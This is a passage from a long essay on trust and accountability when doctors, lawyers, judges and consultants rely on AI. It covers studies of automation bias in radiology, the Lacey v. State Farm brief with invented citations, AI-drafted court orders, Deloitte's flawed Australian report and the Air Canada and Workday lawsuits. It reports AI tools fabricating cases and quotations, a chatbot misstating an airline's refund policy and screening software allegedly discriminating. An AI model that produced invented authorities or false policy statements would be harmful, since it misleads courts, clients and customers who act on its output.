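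Koshmanova and colleagues then interviewed 16 patients and 11 doctors. The patients insisted that a doctor must stand behind every decision, and the doctors accepted this. In Alfano's terms, they vouch for the model. People normally vouch for someone they know well, but these doctors had not designed the software and couldn't see how it worked. One radiologist observed that it never gives "don't know" as an answer. Another would have preferred the developers to take responsibility, and said the software wasn't worth the money if doctors still had to supervise everything and bear the responsibility themselves.

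### Patients with a chatbot of their own

Some patients no longer rely on a doctor alone to explain their symptoms. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had used a chatbot to interpret symptoms, and surveyed 546 more who had also seen a doctor in the previous six months. One interviewee with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news, but the chatbot and the doctor both gave his recent diet as the more likely cause. Their agreement made him trust the doctor more.

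In the survey, people who said the chatbot had agreed with their doctors trusted doctors more, as did those who said it had helped them understand the doctors' reasoning. On five-point scales, each additional point of agreement was associated with 0.15 points more trust, and each additional point of understanding with 0.20 points more. The cause is hard to determine, because people who already trust doctors may notice or remember more agreement. Ding and Wang also didn't adjust for age, education or health, and the chatbot session and the doctor's visit could concern different illnesses.

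Patients can lose trust in a doctor who disagrees with a chatbot. One interviewee had radiating pain, which the chatbot said could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the interviewee trusted the first doctor less as a result. Still, the interviewee had gone to a second doctor for confirmation rather than simply taking the chatbot's word.

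Checking a doctor this way resembles Alice repeating Carol's tests, except that the patient repeats nothing herself and relies on another source she can't examine. The check is also weaker if the doctor has used a similar model, because the doctor and the chatbot are then advisers who share a source. The patient and the doctor may each be unaware that the other has used a model. Many interviewees presented what the chatbot had told them as their own thoughts, and one feared that the doctor would take his use of it as distrust and treat him differently. A doctor who hears a well-informed patient describe the textbook symptoms of a disease might then count this as independent support for her own model's diagnosis.

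Patients may not need to hide their chatbot use. Those who mentioned it generally found that doctors responded well and explained more. The chatbot could also be useful when the doctor didn't know about it. One man was afraid of having a tooth out, which his dentist had recommended. He had learned from a chatbot that irrigation might help, so he asked whether they could try that first, and the dentist agreed.

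### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Ottar was content to leave the model to experienced experts. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which researchers first described in aviation. Several experimenters have tested whether experience protects doctors from this bias by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published one of the clearest experiments, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives its figures. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a BI-RADS category, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the experimenters had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible,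 and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column below combines the two results, assuming 30 per cent of suggestions are wrong, as in those 40.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Copying every suggestion would have given the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The very experienced readers did only slightly better than that, and the others did worse.

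The figures don't carry over directly to a hospital, because a product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would be hard to sell and the readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The figures also compare wrong advice only with right advice, so they don't show how the same readers would have done without any. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a comparison with no advice. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than having none. Correct advice multiplied their chances of a right decision by ten. This presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10 per cent can't rise tenfold.

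In the studies covered by the same review, trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often than specialists did, and people deferred more when the advice was harder to check. Showing the reasons behind a model's output didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. This casts doubt on whether a doctor can check a model by reading its explanation.

The point at which doctors see a model's recommendation also matters. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgment. Explanations that came first had a particularly strong effect. The researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians. The German participants' preference for having the doctor look first was therefore a sensible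 precaution against automation bias.

People may also be poor judges of their own deference to AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI improved the diagnoses of 65 and worsened those of 26. Both groups gave the AI higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could apparently tell that it had influenced them, but not whether it had helped. The students were early in their training, and the AI helped them on balance, but a doctor who relies on her own sense of when a model has misled her may have the same difficulty.

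In other settings doctors are very good at catching the AI's errors. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans missed 45 bleeds, and the radiologists found all of them. The software also raised a false alarm on 12.65 per cent of the scans without a bleed, against 0.17 per cent for the radiologists. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the software had detected. The results may differ from those for mammograms because a radiologist can often confirm a bleed by looking at the place where it should be, whereas a BI-RADS category is a matter of degree. That would fit the finding that people defer more when checking is harder.

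Doctors can also err by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a large language model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model missed most of its benefit. The better models get, the more this mistake harms patients, and it complicates the idea that a careful doctor often disagrees with the model.

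### Blame for overruling the model

A doctor who disagrees with a model also has to consider what will happen if she is wrong. In June 2025 Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues published a study of this in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits and acted as jurors. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient had died after delayed treatment.

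Bernstein's team varied what participants learned about AI. In the brain-bleed case, the share who sided with the patient was:

- just over 56 per cent when the case didn't mention AI;
- 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed;
- nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it.

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Participants judged her much more harshly when the model had found the bleed, but only slightly more leniently, if at all, when it had missed it. When both had missed the bleed, some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal, and only a third of them sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks that people tend to imagine AI as magic and sympathise more with the radiologist once they know that AI makes mistakes. These participants may instead have reasoned that if the AI rarely overlooks a bleed, one it did overlook was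 probably hard to see, so a radiologist could be excused for missing it too.

Suppose a radiologist is deciding whether to overrule a model that has flagged a bleed. At the brain-bleed software's error rates, and assuming one scan in ten shows a bleed, a thousand scans would produce about 96 correct alarms and 114 false ones. She has to overrule more than half the alarms to do her job properly. But if she overrules a correct one and the patient sues, the model's alarm will count heavily against her. She would be safer in court if she agreed with the model, but patients without bleeds would then have unnecessary tests. If fear of blame makes doctors agree with models more often, their agreement also gives patients weaker evidence that the model is right.

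Bernstein and others followed this up with a study of 282 people, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. Penn State Health's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that it used the same hypothetical case as the earlier work. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already in front of her. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it. She wrongly overruled the AI in both versions, but almost 75 per cent of the mock jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when she read it twice.

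Patients prefer that doctors read a scan before opening the AI's report. This order also makes doctors less likely to defer to the AI and protects them in front of a jury. But jurors can only go by what they hear about the procedure, and a radiologist who only glanced at the scan before opening the report could truthfully say that she had read it twice.

Participants in these studies judged individually, without the arguments and deliberation of a real trial. They also decided only whether the radiologist was liable, so the results don't show how much they would have blamed the developer. Berger and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients wanted the hospital, the radiologist and the developers to share accountability for an AI's misdiagnosis, with the hospital bearing the most. In Liège, by contrast, both patients and doctors held the doctor accountable.

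### Whether a model can be trusted at all

The Norwegian patients thought that a machine's mistake would leave them with nobody to blame. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley would regard this as a sign that trust was the wrong attitude to begin with. In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), he argues that people can rely on AI systems, which may be very reliable, but cannot trust them, because the systems cannot be trustworthy. On this view, trusting someone involves counting on their motives, such as goodwill, and software has no motives. Hatherley worries that if patients have to rely on AI for medical decisions, relationships in the clinic will lose some of their trust.

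Georg Starke and colleagues defend trust in medical AI in *Intentional machines*, published in 2022. They argue that an AI system embodies the intentions of people, such as those who design it, so it makes sense to trust or distrust it. They divide trust into reliability, competence and intentions, and ask what would make a medical system trustworthy in each respect.

A hospital might buy a model whose maker has tuned it to recommend expensive scans. A patient who has an unnecessary scan as a result has some right to feel betrayed. On Starke and colleagues' view, she could call the model untrustworthy because the maker's intentions were built into it. Hatherley could reply that the maker betrayed her and that the model was only the means. They would agree that the maker behaved badly, so the dispute seems partly verbal, but it also affects what a doctor should find out. If doctors merely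 rely on a model, knowing its error rates might seem enough. If intentions matter too, the doctor should also ask who made the model and what they stand to gain. A radiologist in Liège was already considering the sellers' motives, and warned that companies selling such tools would try to make doctors dependent on them. Hatherley's position also allows a doctor to ask about motives, but he would count this as a question about the company.

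The dispute also bears on Jøsang's rule that a chain must end with functional trust. If Hatherley is right, no chain of trust can end with a model. The patient's trust stops at the doctor, or at the people who made and tested the model, and everything beyond that is reliance. This fits the Norwegian patients fairly well, since their trust in AI was conditional on the people using it, and Johan called trust in machines much more fragile than trust in humans. But patients' feelings don't settle what it is possible to trust, and people who have grown up with chatbots may talk about them differently. In Ding and Wang's survey, chatbots scored 3.66 out of 5 as a trusted source of health information, slightly above family and friends and not far below doctors at 3.82, though everyone in the sample already used chatbots.

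### Telling the patient

A patient can't decide whether to trust a model if nobody has told her about it. In online discussions in 2022, Stroud, Minteer and colleagues asked 42 patients in the United States what they would want to know about AI used in heart care (*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 2025). Two-thirds thought it important to hear about every use of AI in their care, and 74 per cent wanted the doctor to explain how she had used the result to reach a decision. Participants also asked who made the tool and how accurate it was, and one wanted to know that its tests had included "people like me". That request is sensible because a model's average accuracy can mislead a patient who is unlike the people in the tests, much as Bob's experience of the garage misled Alice.

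Patients in Liège were less united. One compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would never ask about. Another wanted to be told about the AI, so that he would know the opinion was the doctor's own but influenced by AI. The doctors were also divided. Some thought patients had a right to be told. Others feared that mentioning AI would confuse people, or that false alarms would frighten them and lead to pointless procedures.

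Experiments so far disagree about whether patients trust a doctor less when they are told she used AI. Schaffernak and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people accepted a doctor who used AI as readily as one who didn't, and others in which they thought the doctor using AI was less competent, empathetic or trustworthy. Their own results suggest that the findings conflict partly because trust depends on how the doctor says she used the AI. She may lose some trust if she says the computer suggested the diagnosis, but probably won't if she says she checked her own diagnosis against the computer's.

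Disclosure can lower trust without having failed. If a doctor accepts whatever the model suggests, her patient ought to trust her judgment less after hearing about it. A hospital that judged disclosure by whether it kept trust high would have a reason to tell patients as little as possible, or to exaggerate how well the doctor checks the model's suggestions.

Patients may also not take the information in. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 189 of the 850 respondents to their second study who could not correctly say afterwards what the doctor had used AI for, or whether she had given her own assessment first. The wording was deliberately low-key, but participants had read descriptions of four such visits and had nothing else to think about. A patient who has just heard the word "cancer" is likely to remember less.

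The law offers only partial guidance. Zhang (2026) explains in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* that, under the Chinese Civil Code, doctors must always explain a patient's condition and treatment but need explicit consent only for surgery and for special examinations or treatments, such as risky or experimental ones. A doctor who uses a model to help read a routine scan would seem to owe only the ordinary explanation. Zhang proposes sorting medical AI into four levels, based on how much of the decision it makes and how much it affects the doctor-patient relationship. Both the duty to inform and liability would depend on the level. Without such a rule, Zhang expects doctors to protect themselves by disclosing too much, which would make patients anxious and turn the duty into a formality. A signed form mentioning AI might do little for the patient beyond proving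 that she was told.

### What a doctor's agreement is worth

Suppose the patient does hear about the model, and her doctor says that she agrees with it. How much this should reassure her depends on how much likelier the doctor is to agree when the model is right than when it is wrong, which is the ratio Goldman uses. The mammogram experiment allows a rough estimate. The very experienced readers gave the correct category 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they gave a wrong category 54.5 per cent of the time. If they were simply adopting the suggestion in all those cases, the ratio is

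0.823 / 0.545 ≈ 1.5

A patient who knew that 70 per cent of the suggestions were right could become about 78 per cent confident after hearing that such a reader agreed. For the inexperienced readers, the ratio is 0.797 / 0.802, or almost exactly 1. Their agreement would leave her confidence at 70 per cent, so they are very close to Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. Both estimates probably understate slightly how well the readers discriminate, since some of the wrong answers may have been the readers' own rather than the suggested ones.

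The radiologists using the brain-bleed software rejected its result on all 45 scans that it had wrongly passed as clear. If those radiologists agree that a scan is clear, the patient has strong reason to be reassured. A doctor's agreement may therefore provide almost no reassurance or a great deal, depending on the doctor and the task.

Patients' reasons for trusting a doctor don't help them tell whether anyone has checked the diagnosis. The Norwegian men spoke of earlier operations that had gone well, and of staff who explained things thoroughly and made them feel safe, much as Giddens would expect at an access point. These may be good reasons to trust the doctor's skill and kindness, but trust based on them would be just as strong if nobody had checked the diagnosis.

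One of the German participants suggested that the doctor should state or record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A record made then would be more useful than the doctor's later account of what she did. A hospital could use such records to count how often its doctors changed their minds after seeing the model's output, and how often they were right to. Patients would still have to rely on the hospital for the figures, but they would have a reason to trust its doctors based on how those doctors used the model. The main drawback would be that a doctor who always reads the scan herself first saves no time by using the model. A radiologist in Liège reported that the model already saved no time there, because the radiologists looked at the scans just as they had before.

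## Two law firms and a brief with invented cases

A patient usually can't find out whether her doctor checked a model's diagnosis. In a 2025 California insurance case, though, a retired judge learned in detail who had checked what, because he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath. The material to be checked was citations of earlier court decisions, which are much easier to check than a diagnosis because a lawyer can look them up in a legal database in minutes.

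### From an outline to the judge's desk

Jackie Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm, which she accused of denying or delaying cover in bad faith. State Farm had withheld some internal notes on the claim, saying they were privileged, or legally protected from disclosure to her. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to deal with this part of the case, and he asked both sides for short briefs by 14 April. His later order on sanctions is on file with the court, with the lawyers' sworn declarations attached (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025).

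Two firms represented Lacey. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George and the most senior lawyer on the team, was preparing for another trial. He researched the question with two AI tools made for lawyers, CoCounsel and one from the legal database Westlaw, and briefly with Google's Gemini. On 9 April he emailed an outline containing citations to a partner and an associate at the second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI. The associate wrote the brief, using the outline's cases and adding others he had found himself. The partner made general comments. Copeland approved the revised draft, and his firm filed it.

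The ten-page brief had 27 citations, about nine of which were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases, *Booth v. Allstate* and *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, did not exist. Other citations gave real cases with invented quotations or the wrong page. Copeland thought he might have copied some of his research incorrectly, but Wilner attributed the errors to AI.

Wilner found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to read the cases. He couldn't find *Booth* anywhere, and another decision didn't contain a long passage the brief quoted from it. At about four o'clock that afternoon he asked the lawyers to check those two citations. Two hours later they filed a new version with both replaced, and the associate said the originals had been "inadvertently included". About half a dozen errors from the AI research remained. The lawyers had treated the two citations as the whole problem,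 although Wilner had looked up only some of the citations in the brief. He learned about the AI when he demanded sworn explanations, and he thought the second filing was perhaps the worst part. He wrote that the brief had "affirmatively misled" him and that he had almost put the invented material into a judicial order.

### A colleague's name as evidence of checking

The declarations show what each lawyer knew and assumed when the brief was first filed:

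| Lawyer | Knew about the AI | Who he assumed would check the outline's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Yes | The people drafting the brief |
| K&L Gates associate | No | Copeland, before he sent the outline |
| K&L Gates partner | No | Whoever finalised and filed the brief |

Each of them relied on someone else to check the citations, and nobody did. The associate had verified the cases he had found himself, so he had the skill and the database to check the rest. But he used to work at Ellis George, knew its standards, and assumed that an outline from Copeland was accurate and already checked. The citations were easy to check, so most likely everyone was in a hurry and thought it had been done.

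The K&L Gates lawyers had good reasons to trust Copeland. They had known him for years, and lawyers are probably good judges of other lawyers, as Alfano's argument about expertise suggests. But their experience was with research done by him or his colleagues, so it was little help in judging citations from a chatbot. Like Bob's recommendation of the garage, their evidence was sound but didn't cover this case.

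This was not vicarious trust in the AI either, since the firm would hardly have accepted the citations unchecked if it had known where they came from. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using such tools without special training, and neither the partner nor the associate had access. The ban did not stop other firms from sending them AI-generated work.

Copeland could have prevented this with one sentence. Instead, he passed on the tools' citations under his own name, contrary to Jøsang's advice about recommendations. His firm pointed out that he had described the outline as "not intended to be a guide", but that phrase is a warning about the arguments, and a reader could easily take it as modesty.

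Even the clean-up left some doubt about who had checked what. The three lawyers each swore they had checked every citation, but their lists of errors are almost word for word the same, and Copeland mentioned comparing his findings with his colleagues'. They may well have checked separately and then agreed on the wording, but Wilner couldn't have told from the lists alone whether they had done that or two of them had copied the third.

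### The signer answers for the filing

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a long-standing rule, makes lawyers accountable for the documents they present to US federal courts, no matter who did the research. By presenting a document, a lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court read an earlier version of *Rule 11* strictly and held that a court could sanction only the lawyer who signed a document, not his firm. Two years later, in *Business Guides*, the Court held that a client who signs also takes on a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for the document. Under the broader current rule, a court may sanction any lawyer, firm or party responsible for a violation, and a firm normally shares responsibility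 for violations by its partners, associates and employees.

Lawyers also have a duty to supervise. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require a supervising lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and non-lawyer assistants meet professional standards. The supervising lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if he ordered or approved it, or if he learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. In 2024 the association issued an opinion applying these duties to generative AI. Copeland knew of similar guidance from the State Bar of California and admitted that he should have checked his sources and told his team about the tools.

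K&L Gates argued that it should not be sanctioned because it had not used AI, had not known that Copeland had, and had neither signed nor filed the brief. Only Copeland had signed it, but Wilner also relied on the court's inherent power to punish conduct close to bad faith, which can include recklessness with an improper purpose. He found that the two firms had collectively met that standard. A firm could therefore be accountable for passing on unchecked work even if it had signed nothing.

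Wilner ordered the firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered his fees for dealing with the matter, which State Farm had advanced, and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs of nearly $25,000. The firms were jointly and severally liable, the ABA Journal reported, so State Farm could collect the whole sum from either one without proving whose omission mattered most. Wilner penalised no individual lawyer, because he accepted their apologies and regarded the affair as "a collective debacle".

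He also threw out Lacey's briefs and refused her request for the withheld notes. Her lawyers objected that this would punish her, and that the briefs mostly described the law correctly even where the citations were invented. Wilner called the second point a weak excuse. He agreed that Lacey was not at fault, but he thought lawyers would avoid undisclosed AI use if it could lose a client's motion. She owed none of the money, but she bore a loss she could not have prevented. She might try to recover it by suing her lawyers, though she would probably have to show that the notes would have helped her, without having seen them.

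Courts sometimes make clients pay as well as lawyers. In a Mississippi case listed in *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025), the court ordered a plaintiff's former lawyer to pay $4,000 over fabricated material and the plaintiff to pay $1,000.

### Whether the rule prevents false citations

Wilner hoped to deter other lawyers too. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, most of it false citations. It is the best count available, since the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) does not systematically track such incidents nationally. The totals below come, in order, from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Charlotin's *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the software company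 Vaquill.

| Date | Decisions in the database | New entries per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2025 | 129 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | About 3 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | About 5 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | About 5 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | About 5 |

The total has grown seventeenfold since about the time of Wilner's order, but the daily rate has been roughly flat in 2026. If lawyers and litigants used AI more during the year, which seems likely, a smaller share of AI-assisted filings may contain invented material. Judges may also have stopped writing about it, or Charlotin may be unable to keep up. The database includes only invented material that somebody noticed and a court discussed, so the true number is higher.

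These figures show that Rule 11 and the publicity together have not stopped false citations, though they can't show how many there would have been without the rule. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), Willison says he was naive to hope in 2023 that the first famous incident would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. By November 2025, hundreds of US judges had issued or amended orders and guidance on AI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

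One reason is that many of the people responsible are not lawyers. Of the 50 newest decisions on Charlotin's page in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. People who represent themselves sign their own filings, so Rule 11 applies to them, but they have no licence to lose and may not know how to check a citation. Charlotin lists monetary penalties for none of the 28 and for nine of the 18 lawyers. The lawyers' penalties had a median of $2,500 and a maximum of $17,200. At a large firm, $2,500 may be only a few hours' fees, although a report to the bar or an order to inform the client could hurt more.

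Another reason may be that lawyers trust professional tools too much. Three of the 18 entries for lawyers name a product from LexisNexis or CoCounsel, both made for legal work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. A lawyer who would never trust a citation from a general chatbot might accept one from a database she has used for years.

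Rule 11 also establishes who is accountable, but not who does the checking. In the Lacey case, all three lawyers knew that somebody had to check the citations. Some courts have begun to make the task explicit. UNC Law Library describes a new court rule under which filings must include verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". A signature already implied this, but a lawyer who has to state it is more likely to realise that checking is her job, though she can still sign because she thinks a colleague has done it.

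### Orders drafted by judges' staff

Wilner caught the invented cases before they got into an order, but that summer two federal courts issued orders containing false material that came from the judges' own staff. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit against the company CorMedix. Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed the opinion's errors in a letter to Neals. They included quotations that were not in the cited decisions, misstated case outcomes, and two statements attributed to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making.

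Neals (2025) explained that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for the research without telling anyone. Neals had forbidden this verbally, and the student's law school had forbidden it too. Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, gave a similar account of a restraining order he issued on 20 July. His law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, the order named parties who were not in the case and cited sworn declarations by people who did not appear in it.

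Both judges normally put drafts through several rounds of review, including a citation check, but both said that an early draft had gone onto the public docket by mistake before that review. The lawyers in Lacey each assumed that a check had been made when none had, whereas these chambers had a real procedure that the drafts bypassed. A reader could not have known that the orders were unreviewed, because an order carries the judge's name either way.

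Grassley argued that judges should answer for their staff as lawyers do, since a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. In practice, the judges faced milder consequences. Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, not to judges, and neither judge paid anything. They withdrew and replaced the orders, and didn't explain the cause of the errors until Grassley wrote to them. Grassley also complained that Neals's replacement opinion didn't mention the first one, but Neals pointed to a footnote that did.

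Neals put his ban on AI in writing. This makes it clearer, but his intern had already ignored two bans, and some judges and law professors quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) said courts would gain more by embracing the technology. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. They can't print a case that isn't there, so the printouts give the next reader evidence of the check, and the reader doesn't have to rely on the clerk's reputation. The printouts would not expose an invented party, and someone still has to read them to see whether the cases support the argument.

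Other false citations have done more damage. On 5 May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a criminal case, *Payne v. State*. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in the case as users of AI. The prosecutor is barred from appearing before the Supreme Court for six months. In April a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because he had relied on authorities that did not exist.

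### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

A client can also pay specifically for someone else's checking. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. In a letter released by the Australian Department of Finance, Deloitte says the employment department agreed to let it use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. Deloitte's staff later also used AI to shorten a court case summary and to complete and format citations. They went beyond what the department had agreed to, perhaps because footnotes seemed too minor to ask about.

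The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had never written. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) credits the academic Christopher Rudge with identifying the errors as AI inventions. Deloitte first said that its staff had reviewed the AI's output but missed some errors. In an October letter to the department (Deloitte, 2025), its chief executive apologised and conceded that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

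Deloitte also told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of what had caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, disputed this in correspondence released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. She replied that Deloitte had apologised for the faulty references but had never attributed them to AI. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and she asked for the last instalment back. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the price.

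Whether that was enough depends on what the errors imply about the rest of the report. Deloitte maintained that its findings were unaffected, which is plausible for conclusions drawn from the code. But the department had bought the review for independent assurance about a system, and false references give it less reason to accept the parts it can't check. The corrections also took months. Deloitte supplied a new version in September, and the department replaced it in February 2026, according to the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

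Jobseekers depend on the system that Deloitte reviewed, but they were not Deloitte's client. In its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte disclaims any duty of care to anyone except the Australian government. A jobseeker who wrongly lost a payment because the review had missed a fault would therefore probably have to take it up with the government.

### Who was in a position to check

Outsiders found the errors in all four documents:

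| Document | Who found the errors | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Lacey's brief | The special master | About four hours |
| CorMedix opinion | The defendants' lawyers | 22 days |
| Mississippi restraining order | The defendants | Three days at most |
| Deloitte's report | An academic | Up to seven weeks |

None of these people were relying on a colleague's work, and most had a reason to look closely. The defendants in the two lawsuits knew what they had and hadn't said, and they could afford good lawyers. Grassley worried that if this had happened to a poor litigant, the truth might never have come out. Even State Farm, a well-funded opponent, had no chance to challenge Lacey's citations before Wilner read them, because both sides filed their briefs on the same day.

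Checking would have taken the least time at the start. At ten minutes per citation, one person could have looked up all 27 in four and a half hours, and Copeland could have checked just the ones in his outline in less. He was also the only one who knew that those citations needed special care. But he was short of time, and checking would have saved trouble for other people, not for him. Making both firms pay gives the next lawyer in his position more reason to check, and gives the firm that receives an outline a reason to ask where the citations came from.

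## Two lawsuits: whether software inherits its user's duties and permissions

Wilner's order made the lawyers pay, but not the companies whose tools had generated the fake cases. Two California lawsuits test when such a company takes on its users' duties or permissions. In one, a rejected job applicant argues that a software vendor shares employers' duty not to discriminate. In the other, a shop objects to customers letting an AI agent use their own accounts.

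### Agents and subagents in law

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. What the agent does within its authority binds the principal as if she had done it herself. A principal often picks an agent because she trusts that agent in particular, so under an old Latin maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate further without permission. The permission can be implied. For example, a solicitor doesn't have to ask her client before sending papers by courier, because the client isn't relying on her judgment to choose the courier.

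Suppose the owner of a flat lives abroad and hires a manager to find tenants, and he brings in a local letting agent. Under US agency law, the result depends on how he does it:

| What the manager does | Can the letting agent bind the owner? | Who answers to the owner for the letting agent's mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoints him as a subagent, with the owner's leave | Yes, within the authority given | The manager and the letting agent |
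| Appoints him without leave | Generally not, unless the owner led others to think so | The manager |
| Hires him, with leave, to work directly for the owner | Yes, within the authority given | The letting agent, and the manager only if he chose carelessly |

A manager who appoints a subagent can't excuse a mistake by saying the subagent made it, much as a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for a colleague's research.

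The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the US rules, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under this rule, a program can be neither principal nor agent, so an AI agent is not a legal agent and an orchestrator's subagents are not legal subagents.

Air Canada tested this idea in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket straight away and claim the discount within 90 days. A page linked from that answer gave the real policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In 2024 a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution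 Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

Air Canada had never authorised the chatbot to change the policy, but it was still accountable for the answer. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website less reliable than another. A company can therefore be accountable for more than it authorised. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was fairly easy because Moffatt was the airline's customer, using its own website. Accountability is harder to assign when the software belongs to a company that the injured person never dealt with.

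### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is an African American man over forty with anxiety and depression. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools made by the software company Workday, and received no offers. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

US employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday would not have been Mobley's employer. He therefore offered three theories, which Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) sets out: that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer, or an agent of the employers. The agent theory relies on the wording of federal law, because the three statutes that *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites all define "employer" to include an employer's agent. That definition could mean only that employers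 are liable for what their agents do, but Mobley reads it as making the agents liable too. In 2023 California's Supreme Court read the state's own discrimination law as Mobley reads the federal statutes, in a case about a company that gave job applicants medical examinations for employers.

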